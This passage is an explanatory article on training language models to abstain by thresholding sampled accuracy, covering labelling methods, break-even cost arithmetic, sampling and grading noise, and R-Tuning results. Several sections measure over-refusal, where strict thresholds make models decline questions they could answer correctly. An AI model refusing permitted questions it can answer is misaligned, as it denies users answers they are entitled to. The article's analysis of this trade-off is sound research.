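# Training language models to say "I don't know" by thresholding sampled accuracy

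## How questions are labelled known or unknown

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Nothing in this process stops the model from answering when it lacks a fact. If asked which conductor married a certain cellist, it will usually give a fluent answer naming a conductor, sometimes the wrong one. Researchers call such invented answers hallucinations. One remedy is to train the model to abstain, which means declining to answer a question because the answer may be wrong. Abstention differs from refusing a harmful request, which the model may be able to answer correctly.

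Since 2023, several research groups have used similar methods to train models to abstain. They ask the model each training question several times, measure how often it answers correctly, and split the questions at a cut-off accuracy. They then apply supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights to make a target response to each prompt more probable. The target is an answer for questions above the cut-off and a fixed "I don't know" for the rest.

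### Why correct answers can teach a model to guess

It may seem odd to train on anything other than correct answers. If the model already has the fact, a correct answer does reinforce something that is there. If it doesn't, the training process still penalises the model for failing to produce the answer, and the model has nothing to derive it from. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the easiest way to shrink this penalty is what they call an intelligent "blind guess", a single distribution of responses that ignores the question and fits the unfamiliar training targets best on average:

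$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the target for unfamiliar question $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training penalty. If every target is a confident name or date, the best blind guess is also a confident name or date.

Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. In a multiple-choice experiment, they arranged the training data so that the correct answer to unfamiliar questions was B half the time and C the other half. On unfamiliar test questions, the tuned model moved towards an even split between B and C, while on familiar ones it still favoured the correct answer. They also trained three versions of the model on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions with reference answers. The version trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.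 The version trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that response more often instead. The third version was trained with the same number of "I don't know" targets, placed at random, and its refusals were unrelated to how familiar the questions were. So the "I don't know" targets have to be on the unfamiliar questions for the model to learn when to refuse.

Training on unknown facts can also make a model less accurate on facts it already knew. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports that models learn new facts slowly during fine-tuning, and that their tendency to hallucinate rises linearly as they learn them. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar effect in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model tuned on reference answers, about a quarter of them to questions whose answers it was very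 unlikely to know. On 1,000 easy questions that the original model had answered correctly, accuracy fell to 87.7%.

Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning encourages hallucinations. John Schulman proposed in 2023 that it teaches a model the habit of answering whether or not it knows the answer. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, think interference does more of the damage. In their main experiment, they taught a small Qwen 2.5 model 8,000 facts it had not known alongside 8,000 it had, and its accuracy on other known facts fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. There was no such drop when they trained it on known facts alone. To test the two explanations, they taught the model the countries of invented places, some with city-like names such as "Bergadena" and others with random identifiers. The model knew neither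 kind beforehand, so a learned habit of answering should have done equal harm in both cases. With a million new facts, the city-like names lowered accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, and the random identifiers by no more than 4.

That is good evidence about forgetting but weaker evidence about guessing, because Kaplan and colleagues count only errors on questions the model used to get right, while an abstention method mostly deals with questions the model never could answer. The blind-guess account still looks like the better explanation for errors on those questions. Both accounts are reasons to keep the reference answers to unknown questions out of the training data, as replacing them with "I don't know" does.

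### One question through the recipe

Yang and colleagues illustrate their version with a question asking for the name of the dwarf who is a chief character in *The Lord of the Rings*. The reference answer is Gimli.

The first step is to collect ten answers to each question from the model. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, would produce ten identical answers, so the researchers draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Low values concentrate it on the most probable tokens, and a value of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Yang and colleagues use ten samples at temperature 1, as does *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024).

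The next step is to grade each sample. A program can check whether the reference answer occurs in the response, which catches wrong samples such as the one that named Thorin Oakenshield, a dwarf from another book. Cheng and colleagues rely on that check alone, citing earlier work in which it agreed with human graders about 90% of the time on TriviaQA. Yang and colleagues add a second check by ChatGPT, which extracts the short answer from a long response and compares it with the reference. Neither method helps when the reference is doubtful. TriviaQA gives "True" as the answer to whether Thomas Edison was afraid of the dark, so a model that answers that there is no evidence for this is marked wrong.

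In the Gimli example three samples out of ten were correct. The share of correct samples is the question's sampled accuracy, which some papers call expected accuracy. For $m$ samples $y_1, \dots, y_m$ it is

$$\hat{a}(q) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[y_i \text{ is correct}]$$

and here it equals 0.3. The researcher now compares it with a threshold $\tau$. If $\hat{a}(q) \geq \tau$ the question is known, otherwise it is unknown. Yang and colleagues set $\tau$ at 0.1 in their main experiments, so one correct sample in ten is enough and the Gimli question is known. Cheng and colleagues mostly set it at 1.0. For them a question with this score is unknown, although the model has just produced the right answer three times.

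The label determines the training target. For a known question, both groups use one of the model's own correct answers, so the target is something the model can already produce. For an unknown question, they use a fixed refusal such as "I apologize, but I'm not able to provide an answer to the question." They repeat this for thousands of questions and fine-tune the model on the result.

Some methods then use preference training, which makes the preferred response in a pair more probable relative to the other. Cheng and colleagues build the pairs from the same labels. On a known question they prefer a correct answer to "I don't know", and on an unknown question they prefer "I don't know" to one of the model's wrong answers. Unlike plain fine-tuning, this explicitly penalises declining to answer a known question.

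A less borderline example than the Gimli question comes from Yang and colleagues, who asked which conductor had married one of the subjects of the film about Jacqueline du Pré and her sister. The correct answer is Daniel Barenboim. The model's answer under greedy decoding was John Gielgud, an actor, and three of its samples gave Simon Rattle, Neville Marriner and Colin Davis. Such varied answers suggest that the model was making them up, since a fact it has learned tends to produce the same answer each time. After training, the model declined to answer the question.

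Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the model's accuracy on a question. If its true chance of answering correctly is one in twenty, it will get at least one of ten samples right about 40% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$), and the question will then count as known at a threshold of 0.1. A question with a true chance of nineteen in twenty will fail a threshold of 1.0 equally often. At these extreme thresholds, a single sample can therefore change the label, for example through a lucky guess at 0.1 or a grading mistake at 1.0.

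### Whose labels they are

Because the labels come from a model's own answers, they describe only that model. Cheng and colleagues found that larger Llama 2 models had more known questions. They also trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on labels made for two other models of about the same size, Mistral and Baichuan2. The share of test questions it answered correctly fell from 28.6% with its own labels to 18.4% with Mistral's and 8.9% with Baichuan2's.

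Some of that fall occurred because the borrowed labels contained many more refusal targets, and a model that sees more refusals in training declines more often anyway. The scattered refusals in the experiment by Kang and colleagues are better evidence because the number of refusal targets stayed the same and only their placement changed. Some labels will presumably also become wrong if further fine-tuning alters which facts a model can produce.

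### Answering correctly is not the same as knowing

In this line of work, a question is "known" if the model answers it correctly often enough. What a model knows in this sense can differ by a surprising amount from what it holds in its weights.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured the gap between the knowledge models encode and what they output, using three open models and about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They drew 1,000 answers to each question and trained a simple classifier to judge from the model's internal activations whether a candidate answer was correct. The classifier ranked correct answers above wrong ones better than any score based on the model's output probabilities, with an average relative improvement of 40% (57% for Gemma, 14% for Llama). For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. The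 researchers then added the correct answer by hand, and in 9% of the questions the classifier ranked it above every wrong candidate, so the model's activations contained enough information to identify an answer it had never produced.

Sampled accuracy would be zero for these questions, so any threshold above zero would label them unknown. An, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Purging the Gray Zone* that lucky guesses cause the opposite mistake, making a question look known, while formatting failures make a correct response look wrong. A single greedy answer is especially weak evidence either way, because choosing the most likely token at each step can lead to a wrong answer even when the model gives a correct one a higher overall probability.

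Yang and colleagues acknowledge a gap between what a model knows and what it can answer. They argue that even full access to the training data wouldn't settle what a model knows, because models don't memorise everything they read and may fail on a question when it is reworded. They therefore ask only whether the model can answer the question. That seems the right choice for a user, who sees only the model's answers. But a refusal target will sometimes teach a model to decline a question it might have answered with a better prompt or some reasoning.

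### Four outcomes after training

Once the model has learned to abstain, each test question has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the model answers and whether its answer is, or would have been, correct.

| | The model answers | The model declines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct answer | Lost correct answer |
| Wrong | Error | Avoided error |

Filling in the right-hand column requires an answer that the trained model never gave. Researchers usually use the answer the model gave before abstention training. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025), for instance, splits the test questions by whether the initial model answered them correctly, and An and colleagues do the same. This substitute is reasonable but imperfect, because the training can itself turn a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse.

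Three measures can be calculated from the table. Coverage is the share of all questions that the model answers (the left-hand column). Accuracy on answered questions is the share of those answers that are correct. Neither means much alone. For example, a model that answers one question in a thousand, and gets it right, has perfect accuracy but is useless. Over-refusal is declining questions the model could have answered correctly. Yang and colleagues' "over-conservativeness score" measures it as the share of questions the original model answered correctly that the trained model now declines. Accuracy over all questions, the usual way to score a model, cannot reward abstention. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) points out that a guess never scores worse than a refusal when every response is marked either right or not right.

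Comparing over-refusal between papers takes care because refusals can be judged by different standards. Cheng and colleagues count a refusal as justified whenever the model's accuracy on the question falls below their threshold. With their threshold of 1.0, a question the model gets right nine times in ten is labelled unknown, so refusing it counts as a success. If the standard were the original model's greedy answer, the same refusal would probably count as a lost correct answer.

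Tuning a model to abstain can make it decline many questions it used to answer correctly. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark in which models also receive retrieved documents, tested a 3-billion-parameter model tuned this way. It declined 395 questions that had an answer, and before tuning the model had answered 43.2% of them correctly.

The threshold partly determines how many correct answers a method loses for each error it avoids, and researchers have set it anywhere from one correct sample in ten to ten in ten. Moving it changes the labels only of partly known questions, such as the Gimli question, which the model gets right in some samples and wrong in others. A binary label, known or unknown, also discards some of the measurement. With a threshold of 0.1, a score of 0.3 gets the same label as a perfect score, and with a threshold of 1.0, a score of 0.9 gets the same label as zero. A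 graded label, which can be one of several classes, a number or a mixture of targets, keeps more of this detail, but it is not obvious in advance how much a model gains from it.

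## What a threshold costs and saves: a worked example

Whether a model should answer a question depends on how likely it is to be right and on how much worse an error is than no answer. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0 and an error scores $-c$, so that $c$ is the cost of an error measured in correct answers. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering scores on average

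$$p - c(1-p) = (1+c)\left(p - \frac{c}{1+c}\right)$$

Abstaining scores 0 whatever $p$ is. Answering therefore pays when $p$ exceeds the break-even point

$$t = \frac{c}{1+c}, \qquad \text{or, solved for the cost,} \qquad c = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The second form shows how heavily a threshold weighs errors against correct answers. A threshold of 0.1 implies $c = 1/9$, so nine errors cancel one correct answer. At 0.5 an error cancels one correct answer, and at 0.9 it cancels nine. At 1.0 there is no finite $c$, because no number of correct answers would make up for one error. The thresholds used by Yang and colleagues (0.1) and Cheng and colleagues (1.0) are therefore at opposite ends of the scale.

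### Where the rule comes from

The break-even rule is much older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for pattern recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (Combes and Ferrie, 2015) derives a version for quantum measurements, with a loss of 0 for a correct decision, 1 for a wrong one and $\lambda$ for a rejection. A decision with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected loss of $1-p$, so the best policy is to report the most probable option if its probability is at least $1-\lambda$. This is the break-even rule on another scale. In points, an error is $1+c$ worse than a correct answer and an abstention is 1 worse, so dividing by $1+c$ gives $\lambda = 1/(1+c)$ and therefore $1-\lambda = t$.

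Combes and Ferrie also note that if rejecting carries no penalty, rejecting everything is as good as any other policy. With only two equally likely options, they add, rejection is pointless when $\lambda$ is one half or more, since a coin toss does at least as well. In abstention training, therefore, a threshold of 0.5 or lower does little on true-or-false questions, where a model that guesses at random is right half the time. But on a question with thousands of possible answers, random guessing almost never reaches an accuracy of even 0.1.

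Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reach the same rule in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by considering exams. When a benchmark counts only correct answers, $c$ and $t$ are both 0, so even a wild guess is worth making. OpenAI's shorter web article of the same name gives the example of a model guessing a stranger's birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right. By the formula, a penalty of 1/364 of a point for a wrong answer would make that guess break even.

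Kalai and colleagues propose that each benchmark question include an instruction stating a threshold $t$ and the matching penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a mistake. (For $t = 0.75$ they list a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) They cite exams that penalise or once penalised wrong answers, including India's engineering and medical entrance tests and earlier versions of the American SAT. They concede that the penalty would ideally reflect the harm an error does, but they think this is impractical for a benchmark because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

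Chow's rule can account for some errors being worse than others. In *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), the system rejects when the expected loss from its prediction reaches the loss assigned to rejecting. It would then need a higher chance of being right to answer a question about a drug dose than one about a film director. A single threshold for a whole training set requires the same chance for both.

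*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* uses a later wording of the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, in which a correct answer earns 1, an error earns 0 and an abstention earns $t$. Answering then earns $p$ on average, so the model should still answer when $p$ is above $t$. But answering gains $p-t$ over abstaining on this scale and $(p-t)/(1-t)$ on the penalty scale, so at a threshold of 0.9 the gain or loss from answering is ten times as large on the penalty scale.

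### Errors avoided per correct answer lost

The cost of an error is a matter of judgement, but the exchange a threshold makes is simple arithmetic. Suppose a model declines $n$ questions on which its accuracy is $p$. It would have answered $np$ of them correctly and $n(1-p)$ wrongly, so for each lost correct answer it avoids

$$\frac{n(1-p)}{np} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

errors. At an accuracy of 0.1 that is nine errors for one correct answer, at 0.3 a little over two, and at 0.5 one. At 0.9 the model gives up nine correct answers to avoid a single error. Declining is worth it when the avoided errors, at $c$ points each, outweigh the one lost answer, which happens when $p$ is below $c/(1+c)$, the same break-even point as before.

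Each rise in the threshold therefore prevents fewer errors than the last. Declining the questions that the model never gets right loses no correct answers, but each later group loses more correct answers per error prevented than the group before it.

### A thousand questions

This example uses a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions. The model never answers 200 of them correctly, always answers another 200 correctly, and sometimes answers the other 600 correctly. For now, we assume that we know the true accuracy on each question and that the trained model declines exactly the questions labelled unknown.

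| True accuracy | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 80 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Correct if answered | 0 | 8 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 42 | 64 | 108 | 200 |
| Wrong if answered | 200 | 72 | 48 | 35 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 0 |

A model that answers everything gets 524 right and 476 wrong. Adding up each column for the groups below a threshold shows how many correct answers the model loses and how many errors it avoids. At 0.5, for instance, the model declines the questions in the first five groups, which loses 55 correct answers and avoids 385 errors.

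| Threshold | Lost correct answers | Avoided errors | Coverage | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100% | 52.4% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 200 | 80% | 65.5% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 385 | 56% | 83.8% |
| 0.9 | 216 | 464 | 32% | 96.3% |
| 1.0 | 324 | 476 | 20% | 100% |

Comparing a strict threshold with no threshold at all is a poor way to judge whether the strictness is worthwhile, because a looser threshold already avoids most of the same errors. A threshold of 1.0 avoids 476 errors and loses 324 correct answers, but a threshold of 0.5 avoids most of those errors too. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 avoids 79 more errors and loses 161 more correct answers. Raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 avoids only 12 more errors and loses another 108 correct answers.

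The best threshold depends on the penalty for an error. The next table gives each policy's total score, which is its number of correct answers minus $c$ times its number of errors.

| Threshold | $c = 1/9$ | $c = 1$ | $c = 3$ | $c = 9$ | $c = 19$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 471 | 48 | −904 | −3,760 | −8,520 |
| 0.1 | **493** | 248 | −304 | −1,960 | −4,720 |
| 0.5 | 459 | **378** | 196 | −350 | −1,260 |
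| 0.9 | 307 | 296 | **272** | **200** | 80 |
| 1.0 | 200 | 200 | 200 | **200** | **200** |

Of these four thresholds, 0.1 scores highest when the penalty for an error is below about 0.3 times the credit for a correct answer, 0.5 when it is between about 0.3 and 2 times, and 0.9 when it is between about 2 and 9 times. At exactly 9 times, 0.9 and 1.0 tie, because answering questions with an accuracy of 0.9 then adds nothing to the score on average. Above that, 1.0 scores highest, even with a finite penalty, because the set has no questions with accuracies between 0.9 and 1.0. Kalai and colleagues observe that if nobody states the threshold, no single model will be best in general unless it is always correct.

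A threshold that is too strict can lose at most the correct answers the model would otherwise have given, 524 in this set, whereas the loss from one that is too lenient keeps growing with the penalty $c$ for an error. That is some reason to prefer the stricter option when the penalty is uncertain but could be very high. It is a poor reason if errors are merely annoying, since at $c = 1$ a threshold of 1.0 loses nearly half of the best available score.

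Some developers will find it easier to set a target than to quantify how bad a wrong answer is compared with "I don't know". *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) covers two such targets: keeping the error rate on answered inputs below a limit while answering as many as possible, and answering at least a minimum share of inputs. In the invented set, a developer who wants 90% accuracy on answered questions can set the threshold at 0.7, which leaves 460 questions, of which the model gets 414 right. The threshold can be lower than the target because it is the accuracy of the worst questions the model still answers, and the average is higher. If the model must instead answer at least 40% of the questions, the best threshold is 0.8, which gives 93% accuracy.

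When the error cost is fixed, a correct binary label is enough to decide whether to answer, because the decision depends only on which side of the break-even point a question falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point about Chow's rule in the two-class case. With a rejection cost of 0.2, the rule predicts a class whenever its probability is above 0.8, so it makes no difference whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A graded label could still be useful if the cost changes after training or if the binary label is unreliable.

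### What ten samples do to the labels

In a paper on rejection in nearest-neighbour classifiers, Dalitz notes that Chow assumed the probabilities were known beforehand. In abstention training, the researcher has only a rough estimate from about ten samples.

If the samples are independent, the number of correct ones follows a binomial distribution. The chance that a question with true accuracy $p$ gets at least $k$ of $m$ samples right is

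$$\Pr(\text{known}) = \sum_{j=k}^{m} \binom{m}{j}\, p^{j} (1-p)^{m-j}$$

With ten samples and a threshold of 1.0, a question with a true accuracy of 0.9 counts as known with probability $0.9^{10}$, about 35%. At a threshold of 0.1, one lucky guess is enough for a question to count as known. If the 200 hopeless questions in the example had had a true accuracy of 0.05, about 80 would have counted as known, at the 40% rate worked out earlier.

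These are high rates of mislabelling, but the damage depends on which questions get the wrong label. By the first formula in this section, answering a question is worth $(1+c)(p-t)$ points, so a wrong label loses points in proportion to the distance between the question's true accuracy and the break-even point. Sampling noise mostly mislabels questions close to that point. With ten samples and a threshold of 0.5, about 58 of the 1,000 questions get a different label than their true accuracy would give them, but at $c = 1$ the score falls by only 11 points, from 378 to 367. Nineteen of the 58 have a true accuracy of exactly 0.5, so mislabelling them doesn't change the score.

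Noise does more harm at a strict threshold when the penalty for errors is high. Under the ten-of-ten rule, about 252 questions pass when only 200 should. The extra 52 include roughly 42 with a true accuracy of 0.9 and nine with 0.8, and together they add between six and seven errors. At $c = 19$, where the break-even accuracy is 0.95, those errors cut the score from 200 to 121. A developer who requires ten correct answers out of ten because errors are heavily penalized is therefore using too few samples to detect them.

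More samples help, though not in the same way at every threshold. The table gives the chance that a question is labelled known.

| Samples per question | True accuracy 0.05, threshold 0.1 | True accuracy 0.9, threshold 1.0 | True accuracy 0.99, threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 26% | 12% | 82% |
| 50 | 10% | 0.5% | 61% |
| 100 | 3% | under 0.01% | 37% |

At a threshold of 0.1, taking more samples makes the label more accurate. At 1.0, it also makes the rule stricter, because a single wrong answer is enough to label a question unknown. With 100 samples, the rule rejects most questions that the model answers correctly 99% of the time. Thresholds of 1.0 from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same number of samples.

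The typical error of a sampled accuracy also shrinks slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. For a question the model gets right half the time, the error is about 0.16 with ten samples and 0.05 with a hundred. If the model's true accuracy on a question is exactly at the threshold, no number of samples will settle the label, but the label hardly matters there.

### Grading mistakes

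Grader mistakes are a different problem, because they can affect questions far from the threshold. Suppose the model always answers a question correctly, but the grader marks each answer wrong with probability $e$. If these mistakes are independent, the question passes a ten-of-ten test with probability $(1-e)^{10}$.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* gives an idea of how large $e$ might be. Its main grader, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, agreed with a second language model on the correctness of 98.2% of attempted answers, and with a program that matched answers against a list of accepted names on 92.9%. If every disagreement were a correct answer that the main grader marked wrong, a question the model always gets right would pass the ten-of-ten rule with probability $0.982^{10}$, or 83%, using the first agreement rate, and $0.929^{10}$, or 48%, using the second. The rule would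 then label about 33 of the example's 200 fully known questions unknown in the first case and 104 in the second.

Those figures are close to a worst case, because some disagreements go the other way and mistakes are rarely independent from one sample to the next. When the list of accepted names lacks a common spelling, the program will probably reject all ten samples of that answer, while on most other questions it makes no mistakes. If each grader judged a question's ten samples either all correctly or all incorrectly, the two graders would mislabel only about 4 and 14 of the 200 questions. The actual numbers are presumably between these and the earlier figures.

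Either way, these labels do the most harm when wrong, since each one teaches the model to decline a question it can reliably answer. Allowing one failure in ten removes much of the risk. Under the same worst-case assumptions, a fully known question passes a nine-of-ten test 99% of the time with the second model and 84% with the matching program. But a question with a true accuracy of 0.9 now passes 74% of the time instead of 35%, which is harmless if one error offsets no more than nine correct answers.

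A one-of-ten rule is vulnerable to the opposite error, a false pass. If the grader accepts just one wrong answer, the rule labels a question the model can't answer as known.

### Why the trained model may not reproduce the cut

So far the example has assumed that the trained model declines exactly the questions labelled unknown. In practice, the model must predict the label of each new question from the question alone, without the ten sampled answers that would determine it.

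When a model cannot tell a group of training questions apart, supervised fine-tuning pushes its probability of refusing each one towards the share of the group labelled for refusal. Imagine 100 questions about the birthplaces of minor actors, of which the model always gets 40 right and always gets 60 wrong. Any threshold labels all of these correctly, and a model that followed the labels exactly would avoid 60 errors without losing any correct answers. But if the model cannot tell the two kinds apart, it will learn to refuse each question with a probability of about 60%. With random sampling it would decline about 60 questions, losing 24 correct answers and avoiding 36 errors. With greedy decoding it would probably decline all 100, losing 40 correct answers and avoiding 60 errors. Both policies avoid 1.5 errors per lost correct answer, because this ratio now depends on the group's average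 accuracy.

Greedy decoding also adds a second threshold, which doesn't depend on the penalty for an error. Suppose the model always gets 70 of the 100 questions right and never gets the other 30. At $c = 9$ it should decline all 100, since answering them would score $70 - 270 = -200$. But only 30% of the targets in the group are refusals, so the model may well answer every question. It could still refuse if its probability of answering were spread over many first words, each less likely than the first word of the refusal.

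Real models usually have more information than this. Kang and colleagues found that refusals followed how familiar the questions were, and Gekhman and colleagues could read information about correct answers from a model's activations. How closely a model follows a threshold therefore has to be measured. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* measured this in OLMo 3 7B Instruct, an open model, after training it on trivia questions to answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded a threshold named in the prompt. The estimates came from the model's judgement of its own finished answers, adjusted to match its actual accuracy, rather than from repeated sampling. In a single run with four training thresholds, the model answered 27% of the test questions when the prompt named 0.5, one of the four. Applying that threshold directly to the estimates would have meant answering 36%.

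In the main version of that experiment, with two training thresholds, OLMo chose which questions to answer no better than a control trained on another model's labels. The study concludes that OLMo had learned which questions are generally hard, not which ones it could answer itself. For Qwen2.5-7B, training on the model's own labels worked slightly better than training on another model's, again in a single run. OLMo's decisions also scored 0.003 to 0.022 points per question below a rule that, like the trained model, had no access to a finished answer, and 0.033 to 0.068 points below a rule that did.

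## R-Tuning: one answer per question, or a cut at the median

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) described an early and very simple version of the method. They asked the model each training question once and put the question in a "certain" set if the answer matched the reference, or an "uncertain" set if it didn't. With a single sample, sampled accuracy can only be 0 or 1, so every threshold above zero produces the same labels.

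Unlike the methods described so far, Zhang and colleagues also keep the correct answer in the training target whether or not the model knew it. One of their questions is which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of. If the model answers correctly, the target is "Bulgaria", then a question about whether the model is sure, then "I am sure". If the model names another country, the target is the same except that it ends with "I am unsure". They call this method padding. After training, the model answers a new question and then completes the sentence about how sure it is.

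R-Tuning labels a question "unsure" when the model answers it wrongly, but in the training example that label follows the correct answer. The model therefore can't learn to be unsure by spotting mistakes in its answer, only by learning which kinds of question tend to carry the label. Padding also trains the model on facts it didn't know, which can encourage hallucinations.

### Padding or replacing the answer

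In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues test replacing the answer to an uncertain question with one of 16 phrases such as "The answer is unknown." They prefer padding because replacement discards correct answers that could be used for training, and because a model trained that way either answers or refuses, without expressing how confident it is in an answer.

R-Tuning tested both versions on ParaRel, a collection of short factual questions, and MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 subjects. The models were OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, small base models from 2023 with roughly 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 5,600 ParaRel or 2,400 MMLU questions. The test questions came from the same domains ("in-domain") or from domains absent from the training data ("out-of-domain").

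For replacement, the appendix gives the share of questions each trained model answered, and the original model's accuracy on those questions and on the whole test set. The table shows the correct answers lost and errors avoided per 100 in-domain questions, calculated from these figures. Its last column shows what declining at random would achieve.

| Test set and model | Answered | Lost correct answers | Avoided errors | Avoided errors per lost answer | Same, declining at random |
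|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, 3B | 45 | 4.3 | 51.0 | 11.8 | 1.8 |
| ParaRel, 7B | 44 | 5.9 | 50.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| ParaRel, 13B | 44 | 7.0 | 49.0 | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| MMLU, 3B | 6 | 20.2 | 74.1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| MMLU, 7B | 10 | 22.8 | 67.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| MMLU, 13B | 43 | 17.8 | 39.7 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

On ParaRel, the models chose well which questions to decline. On MMLU, the 3B model chose no better than chance, and the 7B model only slightly better. The 3B model lost 95% of the correct answers it started with, and the 7B model lost 85%.

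The ParaRel results look less impressive beside those of a model fine-tuned on all the reference answers. That fine-tuning raised LLaMA-13B's in-domain accuracy from 41.5% to 66.5%, whereas the version trained with refusals answered 38.3% of all the questions correctly. Per hundred questions, the refusal-trained version gave about 28 fewer correct answers and 28 fewer wrong ones than the ordinary fine-tuned model. This is an improvement only if avoiding a wrong answer matters more than giving a correct one.

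Zhang and colleagues also tried a compromise. They trained with replacement on half the data, then switched to a penalty based only on the correct answer or the refusal, whichever the model already gave a higher probability. On in-domain ParaRel, this cut OpenLLaMA-3B's coverage from 45% to 27% and raised its accuracy on answered questions from 83% to 92%. On out-of-domain questions, LLaMA-13B's coverage instead rose from 30% to 56%, and its accuracy fell from 76% to 60%. Because the direction of the change varied, the method is hard to use to control how often a model answers.

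### Scoring a ranking instead of a cut

A model trained with padding answers every question, so a user can rank its answers by confidence and decide later how many to keep. Zhang and colleagues calculate confidence as a weighted combination of the model's probabilities for its answer and for the expression of certainty. They sort the test questions from most to least confident and score the ranking by average precision.

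Two quantities go into it. At position $k$ in the list, precision $P(k)$ is the share of the first $k$ answers that are correct, and recall $R(k)$ is the share of all the model's correct answers that appear among those $k$. In its usual form, average precision is

$$\text{AP} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \bigl(R(k) - R(k-1)\bigr)\,P(k)$$

Recall rises only when the next answer is correct, so this is the average of the precision at each correct answer. Suppose a model gets three of five questions right, and its answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. The precision at the three correct answers is 1, 1 and 3/4, so the average precision is 0.92. If the order is reversed, the values are 1/2, 1/2 and 3/5, and the average falls to 0.53, although accuracy is 60% in both cases.

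Each position in the list is a possible threshold. If the model withholds everything below position $k$, $P(k)$ is its accuracy on the questions it answers and $1 - R(k)$ is the share of its correct answers that it withholds. A developer who wants 90% accuracy can rank some held-out questions, find the last position where $P(k)$ is at least 90%, and use the confidence there as the threshold. If errors later become more harmful, the developer can raise the threshold without retraining the model.

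A drawback of average precision is that it rewards accuracy as well as good ranking. If the confidence values rank answers at random, the score is close to the model's accuracy. OpenLLaMA-3B's score of 24.96% on in-domain MMLU is therefore about what guessing among four options would produce.

R-Tuning scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons on ParaRel and MMLU. On in-domain MMLU, LLaMA-13B scored 68.87% with R-Tuning and 51.93% without it. The clearest loss was on out-of-domain ParaRel, where LLaMA-7B scored 74.61% with R-Tuning and 78.08% without it. All three gains of 10 points or more came from the 13B model, and the other gains were at most 2.3 points. In two of those three cases, the 13B model with ordinary fine-tuning scored well below the 7B model, so some of R-Tuning's advantage comes from an unusually weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues think the larger model's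 confidence was poorly calibrated, meaning it did not match how often the model was right.

The models were also trained on a mixture of five datasets. R-Tuning had the higher average score at every model size, though it scored lower in 6 of the 18 comparisons, including LLaMA-7B on MMLU (54.19% against 63.88%). The largest gains were on HotpotQA, where the prompt includes documents to reason from. On HaluEval, which was not used in training, R-Tuning scored 1 to 5 points higher.

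### What a yes-or-no label can teach

Zhang and colleagues list binary confidence as a limitation. The model can only label its answers "sure" or "unsure", and they think a numerical score would be more accurate.

That is true of what the user reads, but the model's probability of saying "sure" is a number, and one-answer labels are a reasonable way to train it. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each question in a group correctly and can't tell the questions apart. With one sample per question, about 30% of the questions are labeled "sure", so the model learns to say "sure" with a probability of about 30%, which matches its accuracy. A rule that requires at least one correct answer in ten samples would label about 97% of the same questions "sure", and a rule that requires ten would label almost none. After training on either set of labels, the model's probability of saying "sure"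 would estimate how often a question passes the rule rather than how often the model answers correctly.

Binary labels can preserve graded information about accuracy. With one answer per question, a single label doesn't show how often the model would be right, but the average over similar questions can. This works only if the training set contains enough similar questions, and the label for a question unlike any other still depends on one answer.

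### Ten answers and a cut at the median

The unsupervised variant, R-Tuning-U, sorts the training questions without checking any answers. Zhang and colleagues sample ten answers to each question at temperature 0.7 and calculate the entropy of the results:

$$u(q) = -\sum_{j} p(a_j \mid q)\,\ln p(a_j \mid q)$$

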